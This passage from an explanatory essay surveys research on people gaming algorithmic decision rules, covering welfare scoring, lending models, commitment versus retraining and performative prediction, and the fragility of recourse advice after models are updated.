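The department had some reason for concern, since the break at 47 appeared within about a year of the formula's release. But the government had released the formula to municipal officials, and the evidence suggests they were mainly responsible. Hiding it from families would not have stopped officials who already had it. Comparing answers with tax and pension records can catch a false entry whoever made it. Secrecy also prevents a family that loses its benefits from checking whether the department calculated its score correctly.

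### Paying people to fool an algorithm

The Colombian records can't show how accurate SISBEN would have been if the formula had stayed secret. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports an experiment in Kenya that could allow this kind of comparison. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated those of digital lenders, which use such data to decide who gets a small loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid cash rewards instead.

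They first measured how hard each kind of behaviour was to change. In some weeks the app paid participants for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings for each incoming call, and in other weeks it offered no incentive. The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by d units costs a person ½cd², where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. With a reward of b per unit, the person gains bd − ½cd², which is largest when d = b/c. People should therefore change a behaviour more for the same reward when c is low.

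In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report a c of 0.035 US cents for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls, where a higher c means the behavior is harder to change. At these values, a reward of one cent per text or call should produce about 29 extra texts a week but only 2 extra calls. They also found that people could change how many texts they sent more easily than how many they received, and the average length of their calls more easily than the variation in length.

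They then built two kinds of rule for predicting a person's characteristics. The standard rule used whatever had predicted best when nobody had an incentive to change their behavior. In the 2020 version of the study, high earners made more calls and sent fewer texts, so the standard rule for income added 0.625 cents per call and deducted 0.395 cents per text. The "strategy-robust" rule took the measured costs into account. It added 0.542 cents per call, deducted only 0.107 cents per text, and included a separate deduction for evening texts.

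In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners. Some were told only the goal, while others saw the whole formula in plain words, with sliders for calculating what different behaviour would earn. Participants who knew only the goal tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the formula rewarded. Those who saw the formula tended to change their behaviour in the direction it rewarded, but the data were too noisy to be sure of either response.

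Full disclosure reduced the performance of the standard rules by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). When the researchers disclosed the robust rules instead, the loss was 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). By these estimates, designing a rule with gaming in mind avoids more than half of the loss from disclosure.

It is hard to know how far these percentages apply to a real lender. In the 2020 version, phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income and in intelligence scores, compared with 76% for an index of phone activity itself. The rules for income and intelligence were therefore weak before anyone tried to game them. Each challenge also lasted only a week. With more time, people might have found easier tricks, although the researchers tried to allow for this by discussing ways to change each behaviour with participants at the start.

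### Televisions and cover letters

In Indonesia, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues tested whether asking about possessions changes what people own or only what they say they own. In randomly selected provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards to the census it used to decide who could get aid. Björkegren and colleagues report that the television question led people to under-report ownership by 16% in a follow-up survey. Banerjee and colleagues found no change in actual television sales, and the under-reporting later faded. It is easier for a family to deny having a television than to give up one it enjoys. The study gives little reason to fear that asset tests stop people from buying things, but it shows that people may misreport what they own.

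Language models have made another kind of feature easy to change. In a 2025 study of job applications on the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com, the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert found that before language models became available, employers were willing to pay more for workers who had tailored their application to the job, but afterwards they were not. They also simulated a market in which employers can learn nothing about ability from written applications. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often than before language models, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

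Applicants can also adapt to a language model that screens CVs. In a 2025 study, Jiannan Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Candidates whose CVs were written by the same model that the employer used for screening were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who had written their own. The study did not measure how many applicants use the same model as the employer, and most would have to guess which one that is.

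### How often disclosure does harm

Organisations often refuse to reveal their criteria, saying that people would "game the system". The law professors Cofone and Strandburg argue that harmful gaming is possible in far fewer cases than this suggests. For it to happen, the rule must rely on features that are only loosely tied to the quality it is meant to find. People must be able to change those features and gain enough from a better decision to make the change worthwhile. They must also understand how the features combine, and gaming a model with hundreds of features may require many coordinated changes.

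Many disclosures fail at least one of these conditions. Cofone and Strandburg imagine an employer that prefers tall people for stacking shelves. A short applicant who learns this can't change her height, but she can point out that she would be quicker at the lower shelves. If drug smugglers learn that airport security looks for last-minute plane tickets bought with cash, they could book ahead by card. But they may have been paying cash to avoid leaving a trail, so switching could hurt them more than it helps. Other features, such as income in a loan application, are so obviously relevant that confirming their use tells people little. Cofone and Strandburg add that organisations have their own motives for secrecy, because disclosure can expose bias or careless design.

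The Kenyan results partly support Cofone and Strandburg. Participants who knew the goal but not the formula did not reliably change their behaviour in the right direction, which fits their view that organisations can usually disclose what they are trying to predict. When participants knew the full formula, gaming made the standard rules perform noticeably worse. But each rule used no more than three features, to keep it understandable, so the experiment can't show whether complexity would have protected a larger model.

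The Colombian case is harder to reconcile with Cofone and Strandburg's argument. They treat falsified data as a minor threat because the people being judged rarely record the data themselves and can seldom break into a database. In Colombia, the officials responsible for the records had their own reasons to falsify them. The trade in documents behind Canada's job-offer points is a similar case. Cofone and Strandburg also list liquid assets among the mortgage criteria that applicants can't game, but an applicant can inflate her bank balance for a week with money from a relative.

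Cofone and Strandburg are probably right that most disclosures would do little harm. The exceptions in this section depended less on how much people knew about the rule than on who supplied the data and whether anyone checked it. An organisation that cites gaming as a reason for secrecy should therefore be able to name the feature people would change, explain how they could realistically change it, and show why it can't verify that feature instead of keeping the rule secret.

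### Who pays for a harder rule

When the hypothetical lender raised its cut-off from 60 to 75, it stopped approving people who had reached 60 only by borrowing savings. But a good borrower with a true score of 65, who used to get a loan without doing anything, now has to spend €80 on borrowed savings to get the same loan. In 2019, Smitha Milli and colleagues named this kind of cost "social burden", meaning what people who deserve approval must spend to get it. They proved that when an institution makes its rule stricter to protect itself against gaming, any gain to the institution comes with an increase in social burden.

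The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose some applicants have no relatives with spare money and must pay €80 to borrow €1,000 for the week, or €16 a point. They can afford fewer than 7.5 extra points, so they need a true score above 67.5 to reach the new cut-off. An applicant with 62 points and a wealthy brother spends €104 and gets the loan. Another applicant with 62 points but no wealthy brother would have to spend €208, so she goes without, although the lender would have approved her under the old rule. The old rule was also unfair, because only people with cheap credit could get in with 50 points. Raising the cut-off protects the lender from those bad loans, but it turns away good borrowers who can't afford to game the score.

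Real people also differ in how easily they can game criteria. In the 2020 version of the Kenyan study, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times easier to change their behaviour than people at the 10th. Björkegren and colleagues note that if everyone were equally good at gaming, everyone's behaviour would shift by the same amount and predictions would be as accurate as before. An organisation that cared only about accuracy would then have no reason to object to gaming, even if people spent a great deal of time and money on changes that left them no better off relative to one another.

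Checking the data can put more of the burden on people who fake it. If the lender asks for a year of bank statements, a real saver only has to print them, while someone who borrows money to look like a saver would have to keep paying for the loan all year. Cofone and Strandburg argue more generally that a useful feature is easy to show for people who have the quality in question and hard to show for people who don't. But verification can also harm honest people, such as those who keep their savings in cash. In Colombia, officials seem to have done much of the falsifying, but the fourth version of SISBEN placed new demands on families. According to Lopez, people who refuse to supply information face exclusion from the system, and inconsistent answers can lead to legal action. Some people have refused to be interviewed because they fear that their score will change.

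## When committing to a rule beats updating it

A lender that finds applicants gaming its rule may retrain. It collects data from people who know the current rule, re-estimates the weights and deploys the result. People adapt to the new rule, so the lender retrains again, perhaps until the weights stop changing. By then no other rule would fit its latest data better, but the lender might have made more accurate decisions if it had chosen a different rule at the start and never revised it. Binding oneself to a rule in advance, even when departing from it would later look better, is called commitment.

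### How re-estimating falls short

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model a decision about how much to give someone, so suppose the hypothetical lender now sets credit limits instead of approving or refusing loans. Each applicant has a true quality η, which her limit should match, and a gaming ability γ. The lender sees neither of these, only a number x, such as the applicant's savings, and sets the limit at Y = βx, where β is the weight on savings.

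An applicant can push x above η at a cost of (x − η)²/(2mγ), where m measures how easy x is for everyone to manipulate. Each extra unit of x brings her β more credit, so she stops when the next unit would cost her β. This gives

x = η + mβγ.

The more weight the lender puts on savings, the more people game them. The lender can subtract the average amount of gaming, but some people game more than others, so it can't tell whether a high x comes from quality or from gaming. From here on, η and γ are measured from their averages, so both have a mean of zero.

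In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, m is 1, η and γ each have a variance of 1, and they are uncorrelated. The lender's error for one applicant is

Y − η = β(η + βγ) − η = β²γ − (1 − β)η,

and its loss, the average squared error, is

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the cost of responding too weakly to real differences in quality, and the second is the cost of rewarding gaming.

Suppose the lender first collects data when nobody has a reason to game. Then x equals η, and the best weight appears to be 1. Once the lender uses that weight, x becomes η + γ and the lender's loss is 1.00, the same as if it ignored savings and gave everyone the same limit.

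The lender now re-estimates the weight. When people respond to a weight of β, the covariance of x with quality is 1 and the variance of x is 1 + β², so regressing quality on x gives a new weight of 1/(1 + β²). Repeating this produces the following sequence.

| Rule | Weight on savings | Loss after people adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| After one re-estimate | 0.50 | 0.313 |
| After two | 0.80 | 0.450 |
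| After three | 0.61 | 0.291 |
| After four | 0.73 | 0.356 |
| After five | 0.65 | 0.302 |
| Where re-estimating settles | 0.68 | 0.318 |
| Best rule chosen in advance | 0.59 | 0.289 |

The weights settle where β = 1/(1 + β²), at about 0.68. To find the best rule to commit to, the lender instead minimises (1 − β)² + β⁴ directly. The minimum is where 2β³ + β = 1, at about 0.59, and the loss there is 9% lower than at 0.68. After three re-estimates the lender's weight is close to 0.59, but the lender then changes it to 0.73 because that weight best fits the new data.

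### Why the committed rule always looks improvable

At a weight of 0.68, the rule fits its data as well as possible, so lowering the weight by 0.01 worsens the fit only slightly, adding about 0.0004 to the loss. But it also reduces gaming, which makes savings a better guide to quality and takes about 0.0064 off the loss. Frankel and Kartik show that slightly lowering the weight reduces the loss at any settled rule with a positive weight, provided that people differ in gaming ability.

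Now suppose the lender commits to a weight of 0.59, and an analyst's regression on the resulting data gives 0.74. If the lender applied that weight to the same applicants, who have already gamed the rule, its loss would fall from 0.289 to 0.258. The analyst would be right to report that the rule underweights savings. But the next applicants would adapt to 0.74, and the loss would rise to 0.370. If the lender kept re-estimating, its loss would return to 0.318. Compared with keeping 0.59, it would gain 0.031 in one round and lose about 0.028 in every round after the weights settled.

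Commitment brings a modest gain in this example, but it can matter much more when those who are best at gaming the rule have the lowest quality. Frankel and Kartik suggest that this may be true of online sellers, since those who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. In an extreme case, the settled rule is hardly better than ignoring the data, while the committed rule is almost perfect.

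Sometimes the decision-maker should instead commit to more weight on x than the settled rule gives it. For example, a college may value gaming ability, here the ability to prepare for a test, because it helps in later courses. With m = 1 and no correlation, the college should commit to more weight than the settled rule if gaming ability makes up over 38% of what it wants to predict. A decision-maker that wants people to raise x because the effort is useful also has a reason to increase the weight. Frankel and Kartik's main result treats every change in x as gaming, so it applies less strongly to a lender whose applicants respond by actually saving.

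Committing to a poorly chosen rule can be worse than updating it. A lender that committed to the naive weight of 1 would lose 1.00 in every round, and re-estimating would cut that loss by two thirds. Colombia kept its first poverty formula for years after officials had learned it, and the manipulation grew. The lender can choose 0.59 in advance only if it knows how strongly people will respond. Björkegren and colleagues measured this response in Kenya before building their robust rule. If the rule uses several features, the lender should reduce the weight most on those that are easiest to manipulate. In Frankel and Kartik's example, a credit score relies more on the length of someone's credit history, and less on the share of available credit they use, than a re-estimated score would.

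### When following beats leading

In Frankel and Kartik's model, the lender that commits moves first and applicants react. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that which side leads depends on how often each changes its behaviour. The slower side leads, because the faster side has time to find its best response to each move, and the slower side can plan for that response.

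The running example is a spam filter. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers do best to write emails that get past it. If it retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, getting past today's filter is of little use, and they do better to write emails that will make the retrained filter lenient. Drivers on ride-hailing platforms have done something similar by logging off together so that the pricing algorithm detects a shortage and raises fares, then logging back on.

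A simple case of their linear-regression model shows that a decision-maker can gain by following. Suppose everyone can raise x by the same amount a, up to a limit of 2, and the lender again predicts quality as βx. If quality has mean 0 and variance 1, the lender's loss is (1 − β)² + a²β². If the lender leads, people raise x by the full 2 whenever the weight β is positive. The lender's best weight is then 0.2, which gives a loss of 0.8, and gaming adds 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 to each person's prediction.

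If the lender moves second, it retrains to a weight of 1/(1 + a²), so gaming adds a/(1 + a²) to each prediction. This is largest when a = 1. People who foresee the retraining therefore use only half of their allowance, because any more would make the lender discount savings too heavily. The weight rises to 0.5, the lender's loss falls to 0.5, and people gain 0.5 instead of 0.4, so both sides are better off. People also spend less effort on gaming.

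Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as default. In their set-up, only people with the bad outcome can game, again up to a limit. Neither side ever does worse when people lead, and sometimes both do better. In simulations with a limit of 2, both sides did better when people led if 50% or 90% of cases were bad, but the order made no difference if 10% were. With a limit of 1, the order made no difference at any of these rates.

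### Why the two results point in different directions

Frankel and Kartik favour committing to a rule and Zrnic and colleagues favour updating it, but they make different assumptions about how applicants respond to updating. In Frankel and Kartik's model, when a lender keeps re-estimating its weights, applicants take the current weights as given. In the model of Zrnic and colleagues, applicants foresee how the lender will retrain and restrain themselves accordingly. A lender that retrains quickly can expect the better outcome only if its applicants show this foresight and restraint.

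Zrnic and colleagues treat the whole population as one player choosing one overall action. Drivers who log off together come close to this, but most loan applicants probably don't. A single applicant among thousands can't affect next year's weights, so even if she expects the lender to retrain, she does best to borrow savings for the week and let others hold back.

The two models also differ in how gaming responds to the weight. Frankel and Kartik's applicants game less when the weight falls, which is the only reason to commit to a low one. In the regression examples of Zrnic and colleagues, people game as much as their limit allows however small the weight is, so committing to a lower weight has no benefit. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Zrnic and colleagues also simulated people who had no limit but found gaming harder the more they did it. When gaming was easy, the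 decision-maker still did better by following.

The linear example is also unusual in that everyone games by the same amount and the lender's rule has no constant term to subtract that amount. If it had one, the gaming would do no damage and changing the order would bring no benefit. Frankel and Kartik's lender can subtract a constant but still loses accuracy, because its applicants game unevenly. Their model seems the better guide to lending and welfare, where some people can game much more easily than others and few can coordinate.

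Fast retraining can even hurt lenders. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models many lenders and borrowers who gradually switch to strategies that have been earning more than average. Moderate lenders accept good borrowers but also people who fake their applications. Strict lenders catch the fakes but turn away good borrowers who don't pay to strengthen their applications. When 85% of borrowers are good, a repaid loan earns 20 and a default costs 50, the market can end up in either of two states. If all lenders become strict, they earn an average of 17 per applicant. If all become moderate and every bad borrower fakes, they earn 9.5.

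Couto and colleagues found that making lenders adapt five times as fast as borrowers, instead of equally fast, raised the share of starting points that led to the second state from 30% to 52%. Good borrowers would welcome this, since they would no longer have to pay for a stronger application. Couto and colleagues suggest their result may differ from Zrnic and colleagues' because they include many decision-makers. Their borrowers also copy what has worked and don't anticipate retraining, which could matter just as much.

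### When retraining settles down

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative prediction, a general framework for such feedback. Predictions are performative when acting on them changes later data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) explains that the framework covers changes in outcomes as well as features, so it includes gaming, improvement and a school's decision to help a struggling pupil.

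A rule in this framework is performatively stable if no other rule would be more accurate on the data that the stable rule produces, so retraining returns the same rule. A rule is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each rule is judged on the data it would produce. In the credit-limit example, 0.68 is the stable weight and 0.59 is the optimal one. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, a stable rule corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, and an optimal rule corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, where a leader commits to a rule after working out how others will respond.

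Retraining is guaranteed to settle on a stable rule if people react weakly enough. The standard condition is εs/c < 1, where ε is the furthest the data can move when the rule changes by one unit, c is the minimum curvature of the loss, and s limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the guarantee no longer holds if any of the assumptions fails. Even when they all hold, retraining only approaches the stable rule, so in practice an organisation stops when the changes become small enough.

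In the credit-limit example, repeatedly re-estimating the weight on savings can fail to settle. If savings become three times as easy to manipulate (m = 3), a weight of β leads to a loss of (1 − β)² + 9β⁴ once people adapt, and the next estimate of the weight is 1/(1 + 9β²). Starting from 1, the weight drops to 0.10, jumps to 0.92 and eventually alternates between about 0.87 and 0.13. The loss is 5.2 when people have adapted to 0.87 and 0.76 when they have adapted to 0.13, compared with 1 if the lender ignores savings. A weight of about 0.40 would be stable, with a loss of 0.60, but re-estimating never reaches it. Committing to a weight of one third would reduce the loss to 0.56.

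When decisions depend on a cut-off, there may be no stable rule for retraining to reach. Farina and Perdomo discuss schools that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a certain level. Suppose a pupil will graduate with help and fail without it, and the school helps anyone with a predicted chance of 50% or less. If the model predicts 0%, she gets help and graduates, so the retrained model predicts 100%. She then gets no help and fails, and the next model predicts 0% again. The optimal prediction is 50%, which gets her the help she needs, but retraining immediately replaces it with 100%. Farina and Perdomo cite work on public schools in Wisconsin, where the chance of graduating did change abruptly at the cut-off.

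Recent theory shows that better software can't always find a stable rule. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that once people's reactions are slightly stronger than the standard condition allows, finding one is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game. Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the decision-maker choose at random among past versions of the rule. If a learning method's average loss eventually matches that of the best single rule in hindsight, a random mixture of the versions it produced becomes stable, however people respond.

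That result is less helpful to applicants. Two people with identical records could get different decisions because the lender drew different versions of the rule for them, and each explanation would have to refer to the version drawn. Stability also does not guarantee accuracy. A stable mixture does about as well as any single rule would on the data the mixture produced, but a different rule might have produced much better data.

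### What the models leave out

Most of these models leave out drift from outside causes such as a recession. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) adds it, so the stable and optimal rules both move over time and the decision-maker has to track them. A rule worth committing to in 2024 may therefore be a poor one in 2027.

Drift is harder to recognise for a lender that has committed to a rule, because its re-estimates differ from the weight in use even when conditions have not changed. At a weight of 0.59, it should expect a re-estimate of 0.74 under the original conditions. A re-estimate of 0.60 would be a sign of drift, perhaps because gaming has become easier. The lender should therefore compare each new estimate with the one it predicted when it committed, not with the weight in use.

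The models also put few limits on how often a rule can change. Zrnic and colleagues let the decision-maker choose its own speed, and their simulations ran for 50,000 rounds, with 100 or 200 updates by the faster side in each round. A lender that waits two years for repayment data, or needs a regulator's approval for every new version, can't retrain faster than applicants learn. It has to lead, so it should choose its rule with their reactions in mind. A slow approval process could even help by making the temptation of 0.74 easier to resist.

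*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) aims to find a stable mixture using fewer versions of the rule. The number of versions its method needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in the rule. An online platform may be able to deploy that many quickly, but a lender that could release one version a year might need decades for a rule with dozens of weights. Each release could also make the lender's explanations to earlier applicants outdated.

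Competition can make commitment unprofitable. Frankel and Kartik point out that in a market with many banks, one that deliberately underuses credit information puts itself at a disadvantage. Suppose every bank uses the settled weight of 0.68 and one small bank switches to 0.59. Applicants keep gaming as before, because they respond to the whole market, and the small bank's loss rises from 0.318 to 0.330. If all the banks agreed on 0.59, each would lose only 0.289, but any one of them could cut its own loss to 0.258 by moving to 0.74. Frankel and Kartik suggest that government intervention could improve the outcome, and that colluding banks would move in the same direction. A welfare agency or a dominant search engine has less need of intervention or collusion, because people respond mainly to its own rule.

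## What an explanation promises and how an update breaks it

A lender may commit to a rule in advance to influence how applicants behave, but it can also commit itself unintentionally by explaining a refusal. If it tells an applicant that €8,000 in savings would have been enough, she may save the money, come back and expect a loan. Whether the lender owes her one depends on what it committed to by giving that reason.

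### Why a reason reaches beyond one case

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer discussed this kind of commitment in a 1995 article, "Giving Reasons", and again in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). He observes that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. Someone who carries an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. A doctor who prescribes a statin because a patient has high cholesterol implies that other patients with high cholesterol have a reason to take one too.

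A person who gives a reason is therefore presumptively committed to following it in similar cases. The doctor may find that another patient has a condition that outweighs the reason for a statin, but she then has to explain the difference. Schauer compares giving reasons to making promises because in both cases it is wrong to lead someone to rely on a statement and then go back on it.

One of Schauer's examples is *Shelley v. Kraemer*, in which the US Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce agreements that kept homes from buyers of particular races. The Court reasoned that private discrimination becomes an act of the state whenever the state enforces it. This reasoning would also have applied to wills with racial conditions and to owners who used trespass law to exclude people because of their race. The Court did not extend it to those cases, and lawyers call a decision "unprincipled"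 when a court will not apply its stated reason to later cases.

Each reason a court gives also limits what it can do later. Schauer suggests that a court unsure about future cases may sensibly give a narrow reason. The hypothetical lender, which gives 10 points for each year in the job and 5 for each €1,000 of savings, has a similar choice. If it says "we approve anyone with 60 points", it commits itself on every future applicant. "You needed €8,000 in savings, given your two years in the job" covers far fewer people, and "insufficient savings" commits it to almost nothing.

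It is debatable how much of this applies outside the courts, which are expected to follow their earlier decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* notes that in everyday life, a past decision doesn't normally create a presumption that we should decide the same way again. A private lender may seem closer to an individual than to a court. But the entry allows exceptions in special circumstances, such as when someone has relied on the earlier decision. An applicant who saved €2,000 because of her notice has relied on it, so she has a stronger claim than someone who didn't act on theirs.

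### Three tests of an enforceable explanation

Schauer's account suggests three tests of whether a person can hold a decision-maker to an explanation:

- The reason matches the rule that the decision-maker actually used.
- The decision-maker applies the same reason to other people.
- The reason holds for a stated time.

A lender's explanation can match the rule behind the decision more fully than a judge's can. Schauer accepts that judicial opinions often give legal support for a conclusion the judge reached on other grounds, and nobody can rerun the judge's thinking. The lender can rerun its software on the applicant's record with €8,000 in place of €6,000, and if the result is 60 points, the notice describes the rule correctly.

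The applicant can't see other people's files, so a regulator or auditor would usually have to check that the lender treats other applicants the same way. If the lender refused another applicant with two years in the job and €8,000 in savings, it either made a mistake or used a consideration missing from the notice.

A court's reason stands until a later court explains why it no longer applies, so courts don't put expiry dates on their reasons. A lender that retrains its model every few months can't sensibly leave its reasons open in this way. If it tells an applicant that "€8,000 would have been enough" in June, she may reasonably read this as advice for September. Unless the notice gives a date until which the lender will honour that figure, she can't tell whether the lender meant it that way, even if the notice is accurate.

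### Contesting a decision and planning for the next one

An applicant can use an explanation to challenge a refusal or to prepare her next application. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) call the ability to challenge a past decision contestability, and distinguish it from recourse, the steps a refused person can take to get a favourable decision later. Someone seeking recourse accepts the refusal and trusts the lender's advice, while someone contesting it suspects an error, which the lender may prefer to hide. Huang and Grote say a decision is contestable if the person has enough information to trigger a review, even if not enough to overturn the decision.

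The two purposes also call for different facts. An applicant can use information about her savings to plan because she can change them, but a challenge often concerns something she can't change and the lender should not have considered. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom a model would have accepted if he had either had one more year of experience or been white. An explanation that gives only the smallest change might mention the experience and leave out race, his best ground for complaint. An employer could exploit this by choosing which counterfactuals to disclose.

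Requiring the employer to disclose everything relevant soon becomes impractical. A model might still reject an applicant if she were white, and still reject her if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. An auditor would therefore have to test changes to features both singly and in combination, which means 1,023 tests for ten yes-or-no features. Huang and Grote instead suggest letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. The limit would also make it harder for applicants to reconstruct a secret rule by pooling the answers.

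Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, are more doubtful that explanations of a model's behaviour help people challenge it. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's chance of approval. This looks absurd and suggests that the model is wrong about somebody with a record like hers, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong about her.

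Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that should persuade a lender, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. This could be an error in the applicant's record, important evidence that the model ignored, or disagreement among equally well-supported models. If the lender recorded two years in the job when the applicant had worked there for three, her correct score was 60 and the lender should have approved her. She could not have learned this from the advice to save €8,000. She needed to see the values on her file, and Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European data-protection law already gives people some rights to such evidence.

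A later update can't change whether the June refusal was correct, but it can defeat the advice that came with it.

### Following the advice and failing anyway

Suppose the applicant raises her savings to €8,000 while her time in the job still counts as two years. Meanwhile, the lender has retrained its model. The new version gives 12 points for each year in the job and 4 for each €1,000 of savings, with a cut-off of 62. She scores 24 + 32 = 56, and the lender refuses her again. Waiting a year instead of saving wouldn't have worked either, because three years and €6,000 now earn 36 + 24 = 60. Either route would have given her exactly the 60 points the old rule required.

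If the lender had told her to save €10,000, she would have scored 70 under the old rule and 64 under the new one. She would have had to save €2,000 more, which would have been unnecessary if the rule had stayed the same. This safer advice would not have protected her against every update, either. If the new version had given only 3 points for each €1,000, she would have scored 54 even with €10,000.

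Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, made an early attempt to measure how often updating a model makes its earlier advice fail. They trained a model, generated advice for the people it rejected, and trained the same kind of model on a second dataset. They then counted how many of those people the second model would still reject if they followed the advice exactly. Their data included American bail records from 1978 and 1980, and German credit records before and after errors in them were corrected.

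The study compared two ways of generating advice. One looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision, as Wachter and colleagues proposed, and the other recommends only feature values that already occur in the data. The table gives the share of advice that failed after the update.

| Model | Bail, smallest change | Bail, existing values | Credit, smallest change | Credit, existing values |
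|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.3% | 96.6% | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 0.05% | 36.8% | 35% |
| Boosted trees | 0.5% | 0% | 23.7% | 8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 3.1% | 0% | 100% |

No model or method reliably kept advice from failing. Logistic regression was 94% accurate on the older bail records and 95.4% accurate on the newer ones, yet almost all of the advice based on it failed. On the credit records, most of the advice based on logistic regression still worked. Rawal and colleagues also tried advice based on a causal model of the credit data, which accounts for how changing one feature affects others. None of this advice failed with logistic regression, but 96% failed with a random forest.

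A bank can't use these figures to predict what share of its own advice will fail. The bail records are decades old, and the change in the credit data came from correcting mistakes rather than from new borrowers. In a third test, which switched from data on 129 pupils in Jordan to data on 122 in Kuwait, failure rates ranged from 30% to 100% where advice was available, but few organisations update a model by moving it to another country. Still, the results show that an organisation can't infer from a model's accuracy that the model's advice will last.

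Rawal and colleagues also explain why cheap advice is fragile. The cheapest advice takes a person just past the cut-off, where a small change in the rule can put her back on the wrong side. In a simplified case, they assume that the margins by which advice clears the cut-off follow an exponential distribution. If the average margin is m points and the cut-off rises by d points, the share of advice that fails is

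1 − e^(−d/m).

Raising the cut-off by 2 points makes 33% of the advice fail when the average margin is 5 points, and 18% when it is 10. Software that searches for the advice that takes the least effort to follow therefore tends to choose advice that is more likely to fail.

Several later studies showed that ordinary variation in retraining, even on the same data, can invalidate advice, according to *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025). Other researchers designed methods to make advice more robust. One is to list the rules that the lender might plausibly use later and find the cheapest advice that satisfies all of them. For the two rules here, this is €9,500, which earns 67.5 points under the old rule and exactly 62 under the new one. A longer list makes the advice safer but usually more expensive for the applicant.

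### When too many people follow the advice

Advice to applicants can also lead to a model update that makes the advice wrong. König and colleagues describe a company that uses a model to screen applicants for software jobs. In the company's data, good candidates tend to have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so the company advises rejected applicants to get a master's degree or become more active on GitHub. Some of them use tools that post trivial changes to GitHub every day. If enough people do this, GitHub activity stops predicting skill, the retrained model no longer uses it, and the company rejects applicants who followed its advice about GitHub.

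König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if the retrained model still accepts people who follow it, provided the original model would have accepted them. This must hold however much of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice. The problem is closely related to gaming, except that the company recommended the change.

The researchers tested three kinds of advice in five artificial settings and one based on college admissions. Ordinary counterfactual explanations and causal recourse are both meant to change the model's prediction, but causal recourse also accounts for how changing one feature affects others. Improvement-focused recourse recommends only actions likely to make the person better qualified. The researchers then retrained each model on data that included people who had followed the advice, who made up a third of the total.

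In the college setting, where the model predicted first-year grades, the acceptance rate dropped by nearly 80% among people who had followed either of the two prediction-focused kinds of advice. With improvement-focused advice, acceptance rates stayed the same in all six settings. The researchers had deliberately made a sign of being qualified easier to change than a cause of it, so the prediction-focused methods always recommended changing the sign. The experiment shows that the mechanism can have severe effects, but not how often it occurs in practice.

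Even advice that helps people improve can fail. In an example from König and colleagues, half of applicants have a degree. Of those with a degree, 55% are qualified, compared with 45% of those without. Among applicants without a degree, the qualified ones are active on GitHub and the rest are not. Everyone with a degree is active, so activity doesn't help predict which of them are qualified. A model that accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified will accept everyone with a degree and reject only the unqualified applicants without one.

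Now suppose all the rejected applicants get degrees. Only 2 in 11 become qualified as a result, because the applicants the model rejected were weaker to begin with. Once their new records make up a fifth of the training data, the share of degree-holders who are qualified falls from 55% to about 43%. The retrained model then rejects all degree-holders, including those who had a degree from the start.

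König and colleagues prove that advice to change only causes of the outcome is safe under certain conditions, for example if the unobserved influences on the outcome are redrawn before the person next applies, as a patient's mood might be, or if they combine with the observed causes in a sufficiently simple way. It is hard to establish whether a real organisation meets such conditions. A lender would have to know whether saving makes people more reliable borrowers or whether reliable people save more.

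*A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) uses the example of a car insurer whose model treats a minivan as a sign of low risk because cautious drivers tend to choose them. Buying a minivan will not make a reckless driver cautious. The paper proposes guaranteeing only advice that improves the real outcome, while giving a fuller account of the model to anyone who wants to contest a decision. This suits the different purposes of advising people and letting them contest decisions, but a driver who reads the fuller account will still learn that the model treats minivans as low risk.

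The 2021 paper also notes that real improvement may not be enough when places are limited. In Canada's Express Entry system, for example, a candidate who improves her French may be no closer to an invitation if thousands of others do the same.

### When users can't say what changed

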